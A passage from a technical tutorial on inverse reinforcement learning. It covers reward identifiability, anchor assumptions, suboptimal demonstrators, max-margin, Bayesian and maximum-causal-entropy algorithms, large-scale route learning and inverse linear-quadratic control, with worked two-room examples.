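They therefore also study an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments, such as a psychologist who can move the walls of a maze. If a mouse always takes the shortest path to x, it may also value another spot, y, that lies on the way. A maze in which x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 might show that the mouse sometimes prefers y. For each experiment, their algorithm picks the maze that is guaranteed to remove the largest volume of possible rewards. If V is an upper bound on the initial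 volume, the algorithm needs at most n ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of the volume that the best plan of n experiments could guarantee to remove. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, even the best of many attempts with a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5.

### Assuming part of the answer

Econometricians usually have one record of behaviour and cannot generate another, so they tend to add an assumption. They commonly assume that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. For instance, they might set the reward for not buying anything to 0. The approach draws on *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002).

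The formula for the rewards that fit a maximum-causal-entropy policy shows why an anchor is enough. If action a₀ has the known reward g(s), then

g(s) = α log π(a₀ | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′).

This gives one equation and one unknown value per state, and the system has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Once the observer has solved for v, the same formula gives the reward of every other action, with no undetermined constant.

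The equation has a solution whether or not the anchor is right. In the two rooms, the correct anchor for "stay" is 0 in A and 1 in B. Suppose the observer assumes that staying is worth 0 everywhere. The recovered reward then has x = −9. It is 0 for staying in either room, 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back. This reward fits the original behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the data. But at a discount factor of 0.5, it predicts that the agent will head for B with probability 0.989, when the true probability is 0.622. After the buttons swap, it predicts that the agent will almost never head for B, when the true probability is 0.711. The look-alike, which takes v to be zero, is closer to the truth in both cases.

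*Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which predictions don't need an anchor. The safest case is a change that adds a known amount to the rewards and leaves the transition dynamics and discount factor alone. The candidate rewards differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the next state, and they still differ by the same shaping after the addition. Adding a reward of 0.5 for each press that leads to B raises the log-odds from 0.9 to 1.4 whatever x is, so every candidate predicts a probability of 0.802. Percentage changes are riskier because the amount they add can depend on the anchor. For example, doubling the reward for staying in B adds 1 under the true reward and nothing under the wrongly anchored one. Predicting the effects of changes to the dynamics generally does require the missing information.

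We can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two rooms, this rules out rewards for pressing buttons and forces x to be 1. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues give a simple condition under which one policy determines such a reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the links must connect all the states. The condition fails if, for example, every action by day leads to night and every action by night leads to day. Adding 1 to all the daytime rewards and subtracting 1/γ from all the night-time ones would then change no decision. Rolland and colleagues note that the general condition for recovering a state-only reward from one expert is the same as the condition for recovering a reward from two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

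Unlike an anchor, this assumption can sometimes be refuted by observed behaviour. If the reward depends only on the room, the agent heads for B equally often from A and from B, so unequal frequencies would rule out such a reward. Equal frequencies wouldn't confirm it, because an agent pursuing the look-alike would also show them.

The observer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the next car. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case and find that fewer features make the weights easier to identify. If no weighted sum of the features gives a nonzero constant reward, the data can also determine the additive constant that would otherwise remain unknown. But a short list of features helps only if it includes what the demonstrator cares about. Otherwise the method may attribute a missing feature's influence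 to one on the list.

### What imperfect demonstrators add

Several suboptimal demonstrators can sometimes replace an optimal one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume the observer can put an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, but they don't model how the demonstrators make mistakes.

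Let d_k be the occupancy measure of demonstrator k, scaled to add up to 1, and let ε_k be its declared level of suboptimality. The demonstrator's return, Σ d_k r, is linear in the reward, but the best possible return is a maximum over policies and so is not. To get round this, Kim and colleagues introduce a function v that satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action.

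Any such v is at least as large as the optimal value function. A reward is feasible if some such v, averaged over the starting states and multiplied by 1 − γ, exceeds the demonstrator's return by no more than ε_k. These conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle them. The rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraints form the intersection of the individual sets, and adding a demonstrator can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it.

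As a small example, suppose the reward in the two rooms depends only on the room, is never negative and adds up to 1, with a share b for room B whose true value is 1. An agent that starts in A and heads for B with probability 0.711 falls 0.26 short of the best scaled return. If the observer allows for a shortfall of up to 0.27, b can be anything from 0.29 to 1. An optimal demonstrator would narrow this range to between 0.5 and 1.

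If the observer overstates the shortfall as 0.5, the range widens to between 0.11 and 1, which is less informative but still contains the true value. If the observer understates it as 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.69 but excludes the true value, because an agent that strays so often can be nearly optimal only if its reward hardly depends on which room it is in. The recovery theorems assume that the true value is not excluded. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. They acknowledge that better methods are needed.

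The theorems concern recovery of the feasible reward set of an optimal demonstrator, and they measure error by how badly the truly optimal policy can do under a reward that remains. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators has a low declared level and visits states and actions almost as often as the optimal policy does. A more surprising guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward violates some demonstrator's constraint. This happens if the demonstrator is close to its declared limit under a correct reward and switching to the wrong one would raise the optimal policy's return by more than the demonstrator's. Even full recovery leaves the ambiguity of an optimal demonstrator, so the constant reward remains feasible. In practice, Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform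 a deliberately poor baseline policy.

They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that are shortcuts to a goal. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal, so none was close to optimal. Under the recovered reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 on average with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all twenty. The shortfall for a maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to the pooled data fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while the maximum-entropy method's fell from 0.594 to 0.330. The declared level was 0.1 for every demonstrator, so these results don't show how quickly performance suffers when the levels are wrong.

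### Choosing from the rewards that remain

If several rewards remain, most algorithms return one of them, using a rule such as the largest margin or the highest entropy. A Bayesian observer would instead start with a prior distribution over rewards and average over those that fit the behaviour. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy with the best average value is also the best policy for the average reward, so planning requires only that one reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that this still holds in a new environment and under added constraints.

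The average depends on the prior. Lazzati and Metelli show that a popular choice, the uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They replace it with a uniform distribution over a set bounded by the values and advantages that the rewards produce, where an advantage is an action's Q-value minus the value of the state. For an optimal demonstrator, this gives every deterministic policy the same prior weight. With this prior, the average, or centroid, for an optimal demonstrator assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's action in each visited state and 0 to the alternatives. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the centroid is log π(a | s).

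That second formula is the look-alike reward, so a machine that plans with this centroid will keep pressing the old buttons even after they swap effects. Lazzati and Metelli find the same tendency in simulations. When they reverse the directions of the arrow keys in a grid, the machine tends to replay the expert's key presses. Giving equal weight to every policy is one reasonable way to express ignorance, but here it effectively assumes that the agent cares about buttons rather than rooms. An observer who thinks otherwise should build that belief into the prior.

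The remaining option is to keep every feasible reward and prepare for the worst one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss and report that loss with it. For example, to estimate how much better one policy is than another, their method finds the smallest and largest differences that any feasible reward allows, answers with the midpoint, and gives half the width of the range as the maximum error.

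In their example, a simulated person, Alice, attaches rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including one demonstration, narrow this value to between −0.62 and 1.02. The answer given is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers, and a single recovered reward would not have shown that.

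Choosing for the worst case can be too cautious, and it is often hard to compute in planning problems. In the two rooms, suppose a machine takes over in A after the buttons swap, knowing only that x is either 0 or 1. Always heading for B earns 9 if the agent cares about rooms and nothing if it cares about buttons. Repeating the agent's old presses does the reverse. Pressing at random earns 4.5 either way, so it is the worst-case choice. If the agent is still available, it would be better to first watch it make twenty presses with the new wiring.

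## Recovering rewards when states and actions can be listed

When a computer can list every state and action, it can find the best behaviour for any proposed reward by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge. IRL then becomes a search through rewards, with planning as a subroutine. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, every algorithm also needs a rule for choosing what to return.

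### The largest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell chose the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by the largest margin. Their linear programme takes as input the transition dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's whole policy, which they assume is optimal. It solves for the rewards R(s), subject to the inequalities that define the feasible reward set. For each state, it calculates how much higher the expected value of the next state is after the demonstrator's action than after the best alternative, and it maximises the sum of these gaps.

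The programme outputs one reward per state. Doubling these rewards doubles every gap, so their size must be limited. Ng and Russell added a bound R_max on the size of each reward and a penalty λ Σ|R(s)| that favours rewards of zero in most states (Brown University, 2024, lecture slides).

In the two rooms, an optimal agent always heads for B, and the gap in either room is R(B) − R(A). With a bound of 1, the solver maximises

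2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

The method returns a reward of 1 for B and −1 for A when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. The first answer ranks policies correctly, but the bound alone determines the size of the rewards. The method also fails if the demonstrator is inconsistent. An agent that sometimes heads for A can be optimal only if the rooms are equally good, so only constant rewards fit its behaviour.

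### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice between rewards by aiming for a policy instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s) of k known features, each between 0 and 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects:

μ(π) = E Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t).

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). If two policies have feature expectations within ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert by closely matching the expert's feature expectations, without knowing w.

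The inputs are the features, the transition dynamics and the expert's trajectories, whose average gives μ_E. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w · φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

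The algorithm outputs a list of policies. Some mixture of these policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithmic factor. They also show that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With one feature and a discount factor of 0.9, about 740 trajectories give a 95% probability of a return within 1 of the expert's, on a scale that runs to 10. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the part of the reward they miss.

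The two-room example shows how little this reveals about the reward. Suppose the only feature is presence in B, and the demonstrator starts in A and heads for B with probability 0.711 at each step, which gives 6.40 discounted visits to B. The algorithm starts with a policy that always heads for A and collects 0. The weight w = 1 gives the demonstrator the largest margin over this policy, and the optimal policy for that weight always heads for B and collects 9. No weight now makes the demonstrator better than both policies, so the next search returns w = 0 and the algorithm stops. A mixture that uses the second policy with probability 0.711 matches the demonstrator's 6.40. But in any one run, the mixture either stays in A or goes straight to B and stays there, while the demonstrator moves back and forth.

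*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a concrete example. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, then driving in circles on that trip until it reached them.

### Margins with room for error

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, returned to choosing a reward, but replaced the strict inequalities with a loss that tolerates some violations. Their inputs are demonstrations, features and a measure of how far any other path departs from the demonstrated one. The demonstrated path should beat every alternative by a margin that grows with this distance, so a nearly identical path need be only slightly worse. For a demonstration τ, the loss to minimise is

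max over paths τ′ of [reward(τ′) + margin(τ, τ′)] − reward(τ).

To reduce it, the algorithm adds the margin to the current reward as a bonus for disagreeing with the demonstration, and finds the best path under the total. It then raises the weights of features that are more common on the demonstrated path than on this one, lowers the weights of those that are less common, and repeats. A further term keeps the weights small. The output is a set of weights, and each round needs only a route planner. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to construct new features as it runs, and applied it to outdoor robots and legged locomotion.

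The method works poorly when no reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than the alternatives. In the two-room example, suppose the margin is m, discounted like the reward, for each step that a rival path spends in a different room from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator heads for B with probability p, the average loss per step is m + w(1 − 2p) for a weight w between −m and m, and (1 − p)(w + m) for w above m. For any p between one half and 1, the loss falls until w reaches m and then rises. If the term favouring small weights is weak, the algorithm therefore returns w = m whether the demonstrator prefers B slightly or almost never leaves it.

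### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the rewards and gave each a probability. The inputs are the transition dynamics, recorded pairs of states and actions, and a prior distribution over rewards. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the posterior distribution is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π_i π_R(a_i | s_i),

where π_R is the softmax of the optimal Q-values for R. Computing the constant of proportionality would require a sum over every possible reward. Their procedure, PolicyWalk, instead takes a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability:

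1. Start at some point on a grid of possible rewards and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward, which differs slightly in one state.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal, and update it if not.
4. Move to the proposal if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

After many steps, the visited rewards form a sample from the posterior, which the observer can average or use to measure uncertainty. Suppose an observer of the two rooms sees ten presses, seven of which lead to B, and initially considers all weights on B equally likely. These presses are 2.27 times as probable under a weight of 1 as under a weight of 0. The walk would therefore always accept a proposed move from 0 to 1, and would accept the reverse move with probability 0.44. The posterior centres on about 0.94,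 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, so ten presses leave some doubt about whether the agent prefers B.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation, because the walk may need thousands of proposals and each requires some planning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) walks through Q-values instead of rewards. It then works out the reward that each set of Q-values implies, which takes one application of the Bellman equation and no planning. This also makes it easy to calculate which direction raises the posterior probability, so the walk can take better steps. On discrete problems, the method scales better than PolicyWalk.

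Another objection is that the behaviour model can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three equally good routes from one place to another, two of which share their first road. A Boltzmann-rational driver is equally likely to take either first road, and so takes the separate route 50% of the time and each of the other two 25% of the time. The split can differ on the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues prefer a model in which equally good routes are equally likely. But in that model, oddly, duplicating an option makes the place that offers it more attractive, as the spare "switch" button illustrated earlier.

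### Maximum causal entropy

Their proposal was to match features, as Abbeel and Ng did, and to choose among the matching distributions the one with the greatest entropy. That distribution shows no preference beyond what the feature counts require. Ziebart later replaced the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact derivation for a task of T steps. The problem is to find the policy that maximises

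H(π) = −E_π Σ_t γ^t log π_t(a_t | s_t)

subject to μ(π) = μ_E, with action probabilities that add up to 1 in every state. Features may now depend on the action too. Attaching a multiplier to each feature constraint gives the Lagrangian

L(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_E).

For a fixed θ, the term θ · μ_E is constant. The remaining terms are the expected discounted sum of θ · φ plus entropy, which is the objective of a maximum-causal-entropy agent with reward θ · φ. The multipliers are therefore reward weights, although the original problem did not include a reward.

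For a given θ, the best policy is therefore the softmax policy given by the soft Bellman equation at temperature 1, so log π_t(a | s) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s). The only change from the earlier version is that the soft values depend on the time t, because the task ends after T steps.

The weights still have to make the features match. Let g(θ) be the largest value of L for a given θ. A small change in θ also changes the best policy, but at a maximum this has no first-order effect on L. The gradient of g is therefore μ(π_θ) − μ_E. The method of multipliers calls for the θ that minimises g, so each update is

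θ ← θ + η(μ_E − μ(π_θ)),

where η is the step size. The weight of a feature rises if the expert collects more of it than the model does, and falls if the expert collects less. For any one policy, L is linear in θ, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The search therefore can't get stuck in a minimum that is only local.

The same update maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The log-probability of each observed action is Q_t − V_t, which is the reward plus the discounted next value minus the present value. When we sum these with weights γ^t, the intermediate values cancel, leaving θ · μ_E − V_0(s_0), which is −g(θ). With random transitions, the cancellation is exact only if the recorded outcomes occur at their true frequencies, so it is approximate for a small sample. Maximum likelihood also allows rewards that are not weighted sums, including neural networks.

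The inputs are the expert's feature counts, the transition dynamics and a starting guess for θ. Each round has three parts:

1. **Backward pass.** Set the values after the final step to zero and apply the soft Bellman equation from the last step to the first. This gives the policy. If there is no final step, repeat the equation until the values settle.
2. **Forward pass.** Start with the distribution D_0 over starting states and compute D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} D_t(s) π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). Adding up the features with weights γ^t gives μ(π_θ).
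3. **Update.** Move θ by η times the difference between the expert's feature counts and the model's.

The output is a set of reward weights and a single policy that matches the expert's features.

### Two steps in the two rooms

The only feature is again whether the agent is in B, and its weight is θ. The agent starts in A, and the expert makes 6.40 discounted visits to B.

At θ = 0, the backward pass gives both rooms the same value, so the model presses at random. The forward pass gives 9 × 0.5 = 4.50 discounted visits. The gradient is 6.40 − 4.50 = 1.90, and a step size of 0.3 moves the weight to 0.57.

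In the second round, B is worth 0.57 more than A. The log-odds of heading for B are 0.9 × 0.57 = 0.51, so the probability is 0.625, which gives 5.63 visits. The gradient is now 0.77, and the weight moves to 0.80. A third step takes it to 0.90, and each later step roughly halves the remaining distance to 1.

The algorithm finds the true weight because the feature list excludes the look-alike reward. If we add a second feature that counts presses of the button that led to B, a whole line of weights reproduces the behaviour. Maximum entropy selects a single policy but does not reduce this ambiguity in the reward. Starting from zero, gradient steps end at about 0.45 for being in B and 0.50 for pressing the button. These weights match the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but the split between them depends only on the starting point and the scale of the features. If the buttons then swapped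 effects, the recovered reward would predict a probability of 0.476 for heading to B, when the true probability is 0.711.

### Why the 2008 version favours risk

The original algorithm makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer show that this agrees with maximum causal entropy when the environment is deterministic. For environments with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. They presented this as an approximation for cases where the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

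In the backward pass under causal entropy, the value of an action includes the average of V(s′) over the possible next states. The 2008 version replaces this average with log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′), which is at least as large and gives the best outcomes much more weight, as if the agent could partly choose which outcome occurs.

In Gleave and Toyer's example, an agent can take a sure route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a penalty of 100 otherwise. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, so a causal-entropy agent practically never takes it. Without discounting, the 2008 version gives the sure route a weight of e and the shortcut a weight of 0.5e plus a negligible amount for the penalty. It therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut one time in three, and would predict the same if the penalty were a million.

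An observer who fitted this model to someone who sensibly avoided the shortcut would have to invent another reason for the choice. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) attributes this fault to a bonus for randomness in the environment, which can draw a learned policy towards unpredictable states. Causal entropy removes that bonus and has become the usual form of the maximum entropy principle. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for instance, extends it to large populations in which each agent responds to the population as a whole, and to agents whose objective is long-run average reward.

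### The econometricians' algorithms

Rust had estimated Harold Zurcher's costs in much the same way two decades earlier. His nested fixed-point algorithm takes the recorded choices, the transition probabilities and a formula for the reward with unknown parameters θ. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for the current θ. An outer loop uses the resulting policy to compute the log-likelihood of the recorded choices, Σ_i log π_θ(a_i | s_i), and adjusts θ to increase it.

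Private Gumbel shocks and an entropy bonus produce the same π_θ, so maximum-causal-entropy IRL maximises this likelihood too, except for the weighting. Econometricians usually weight every recorded choice equally, whereas the derivation above weights a choice at time t by γ^t. If the model is correct, both versions approach the same behaviour as the data grow.

Each new θ requires planning from scratch. Rawat and Rust note that one pass of the Bellman equation takes about |A||S|² operations for |S| states and |A| actions, or fewer if most transitions are impossible. The passes also converge slowly when the discount factor is close to 1. The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables, so a grid with 100 points for each of four variables has 100 million states.

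Hotz and Miller's approach avoids the repeated planning by first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. Let π̂(a | s) be the observed frequency of each action. If the demonstrator continues to act this way, the soft values satisfy

V(s) = Σ_a π̂(a | s) [r_θ(s, a) − log π̂(a | s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

With π̂ fixed, this equation is linear in V and has no maximum or log-sum-exp. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, V is a term that doesn't depend on θ plus another weighted sum with the same weights. After the observer solves the linear system once, estimating θ is an ordinary logistic regression.

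In the two rooms, the observed probability of 0.711 implies 6.40 future visits to B for an agent now in A, and 7.40 for an agent now in B. The expected entropy is the same from both rooms, so the log-odds of heading for B are 0.9 × (7.40 − 6.40) × θ. Setting this equal to the observed log-odds of 0.9 gives θ = 1 without any search.

This method depends more on the data than the nested algorithm does. It needs a reasonable estimate of every choice probability, including those in states that the demonstrator seldom visits. An action that never appears in the record has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so the observer must smooth the frequencies. The nested algorithm can work with sparser records because its few parameters connect all the states.

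### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues ran the first large test of maximum-entropy IRL on drivers' route choices. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, collecting over 100,000 miles of GPS data. They modelled the road network as a deterministic environment with more than 300,000 road segments as states, and described each route with 22 features, such as miles of each road type and number of left turns. To save time, they considered only a class of reasonably good paths. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

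| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational, best route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, but the Boltzmann model did nearly as well, so most of maximum entropy's advantage over the fastest route came from learning preferences at all. All drivers also shared one set of weights, which could hide a lot of variation in their preferences. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* surveyed 21 student drivers about seven routes between two familiar places, and no more than eight agreed on a favourite under any given conditions.

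*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same family of methods to a network of 200 million states, using 110 million trips to train a reward with 360 million parameters. To reach that scale, it assumed deterministic, undiscounted travel and used fixed predictions of travel time instead of live ones. It divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. It also merged road segments that offered no choice and split up unusually complex junctions. Together, these two changes made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. The final training run took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster.

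Maximum entropy is difficult to use without a discount, because drivers could circle forever. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads, each with reward −c. There are then 2ⁿ routes of n steps, each with weight exp(−cn). If c is below log 2, about 0.69, their total weight grows with n, and the model puts most of its probability on endless journeys. The Google Maps study handled this by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully.

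It also combined the earlier algorithms into one. Its planner weights all paths over the next H steps as maximum entropy does, then follows the single best route. An unlimited H gives maximum entropy, H = 1 gives the Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL, and H = 0 gives maximum-margin planning. With H = 10, it produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

The main result is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, measured as the share of trips for which the highest-reward route exactly matches the driver's actual route. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% under Google's hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, about 7 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters, and comes from nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were not available.

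In those nine areas, the choice of algorithm mattered much less than the form of the reward. The new method beat the next-best IRL method by only about 0.2 percentage points. Replacing a weighted-sum reward with a neural network plus a separate parameter for every road segment raised the method's driving accuracy from 45.5% to 50.3%.

Because of those separate parameters, the algorithm can match routes better without better explaining what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The algorithm corrected the error by giving that segment a large positive reward, though drivers presumably don't value the gate itself. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, many of whom probably followed its suggestions, so an exact match may partly measure agreement with earlier recommendations. It does not measure whether travellers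 arrived sooner or were happier with the route.

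## Continuous control when the dynamics are known

A car's speed and steering angle are real numbers, so their possible values cannot all be listed the way Google could list every road segment. Rounding them to a grid makes the list finite, but it can still be too long to use. An arm with seven joints has an angle and a velocity for each joint, so even ten grid points per variable give 10¹⁴ states. Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty in general. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that the worst-case work of computing a value function to within ε grows at least as fast as 1/((1 − γ)ε) to the power 2d_s + d_c, where d_s and d_c are the numbers of continuous state and action variables. For the arm, which has 14 state variables and one torque per joint, the exponent is 35.

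A noisy demonstrator adds another problem, because the sum that normalises the softmax becomes an integral over actions, ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da, which seldom has a closed form. An algorithm that replans for every candidate reward faces both problems each time. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) recount in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* that Abbeel and colleagues tried to apply apprenticeship learning to aerobatic helicopter flight, then gave up and recorded reference trajectories from human pilots instead.

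An observer who knows the dynamics can avoid the repeated planning. Many of the methods for doing this come from control engineering, where the problem has been known since Kalman as inverse optimal control. Engineers usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

### One dimension

Suppose an agent at position x moves by u, so that x′ = x + u, and pays qx² + ru² at each step, without discounting. Here q is the price of being away from zero and r is the price of moving. This is a linear-quadratic problem, meaning that the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The lowest total future cost then has the form px², and the Bellman equation is

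px² = min_u [qx² + ru² + p(x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives ru + p(x + u) = 0, so u = −kx with k = p/(r + p). Putting this back into the equation gives p = q + rk. But p also equals rk/(1 − k), so

q/r = k²/(1 − k).

An agent that halves its distance from zero at each step has k = 0.5, so q/r = 0.5. A single move from any nonzero position reveals this ratio. The optimal agent in the two rooms revealed only that B was at least as good as A, because it had only two options. Here the agent could have moved slightly more or slightly less, so its choice shows exactly where the two costs balance.

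The formula also shows that an agent that overshoots, with k = 1.2, isn't optimal for any positive q and r. When k is close to 1, small errors in measuring it greatly change the inferred ratio. A k of 0.90 implies a ratio of 8.1, while a k of 0.95 implies 18.05. The ratio also depends on the discount factor. If the agent with k = 0.5 discounts by 0.9 per step, the true ratio is 0.61.

Only the ratio of the costs is determined, because doubling both leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. For a maximum-causal-entropy agent, the Q-values are quadratic in u, so the integral has a closed form and the actions follow a Gaussian distribution with mean −kx and variance α/(2(r + p)). The variance therefore also gives the size of the costs relative to the temperature α.

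These results depend on the assumed form of the cost. If the cost may also include the product xu, then 2(u + 0.5x)² produces the same behaviour as 0.5x² + u². This new cost penalises only departures from the rule u = −0.5x, so it is the continuous version of the look-alike reward. The difference between the two costs is (x + u)² − x², which is potential shaping. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (2014) gives the continuous-time counterpart, which adds the rate of change of some function g along the trajectory.

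### Several dimensions

In higher dimensions, even a cost with no products of states and actions can remain ambiguous. Take an agent with position y and velocity v, where y′ = y + v and v′ = v + u, and suppose it minimises the total of y² + v² + u². Adding 0.5(y² − y′²) at every step changes the cost to

y² − yv + 0.5v² + u².

The two costs again differ only by potential shaping, so they produce the same behaviour, even though the second puts half as much weight on speed and is reduced by movement away from zero.

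Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) show in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* that a linear control rule with n state variables and m controls consists of mn numbers, so it can determine at most mn cost parameters. In the example, the rule has two numbers and the state cost has three. For a vehicle moving in three dimensions, with six state variables and three controls, the rule has 18 numbers, while a general quadratic cost has 26 parameters after fixing the scale. Allowing only squared terms reduces the 26 to 8, which may be few enough, but a low count doesn't guarantee that the cost can be recovered. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) gives the exact conditions under which two state costs produce the same rule over an unlimited time.

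A deadline helps identify the cost, as it did in discrete problems, because the control rule changes as the deadline approaches and each change supplies new equations. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) proves that these changing rules determine the state cost uniquely under certain conditions, if the observer knows the control cost. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) points out that when an agent steers towards an unknown target, an observer can't determine the target in any direction the agent doesn't care about, such as altitude for a drone that ignores its altitude.

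Jin and colleagues study agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first action and then plan again, as many robots do. They show that with exact observations and a purely quadratic cost, a new observation adds nothing if its state is a linear combination of states already seen, because every cost that fits the earlier observations predicts the same action there. If the state consists of a position and a velocity, for example, further observations add nothing after two whose states are not multiples of each other.

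Their test had a two-dimensional state, eight exact observations and an expert that planned ten steps ahead. They then used the recovered cost to predict how the expert would act if it planned only four or two steps ahead. On 1,000 new states, the mean errors were 0.16 and 0.38 respectively, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for a control rule fitted directly to the actions. The recovered cost was somewhat wrong, as the two numbers in the rule were too few to determine its three unknown parameters, but it still transferred much better than the fitted rule.

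In continuous time, the one-dimensional formula simplifies to q/r = k². *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) shows that a deadline can make it possible to recover unknown dynamics as well. The observer sees the motion of the controlled system, described by the matrix A − BK(t), where A and B are the unknown dynamics and K(t) is the time-varying control rule. A and B could not be separated if K(t) were constant, but if it varies enough, the observer can recover them and then the cost. The proof requires sufficiently varied starting states, a final cost that is a known multiple of the running cost, and a further condition that different costs produce different observed behaviour. The error bounds worsen rapidly as any of these sources of information weakens.

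### Violations of the optimality conditions

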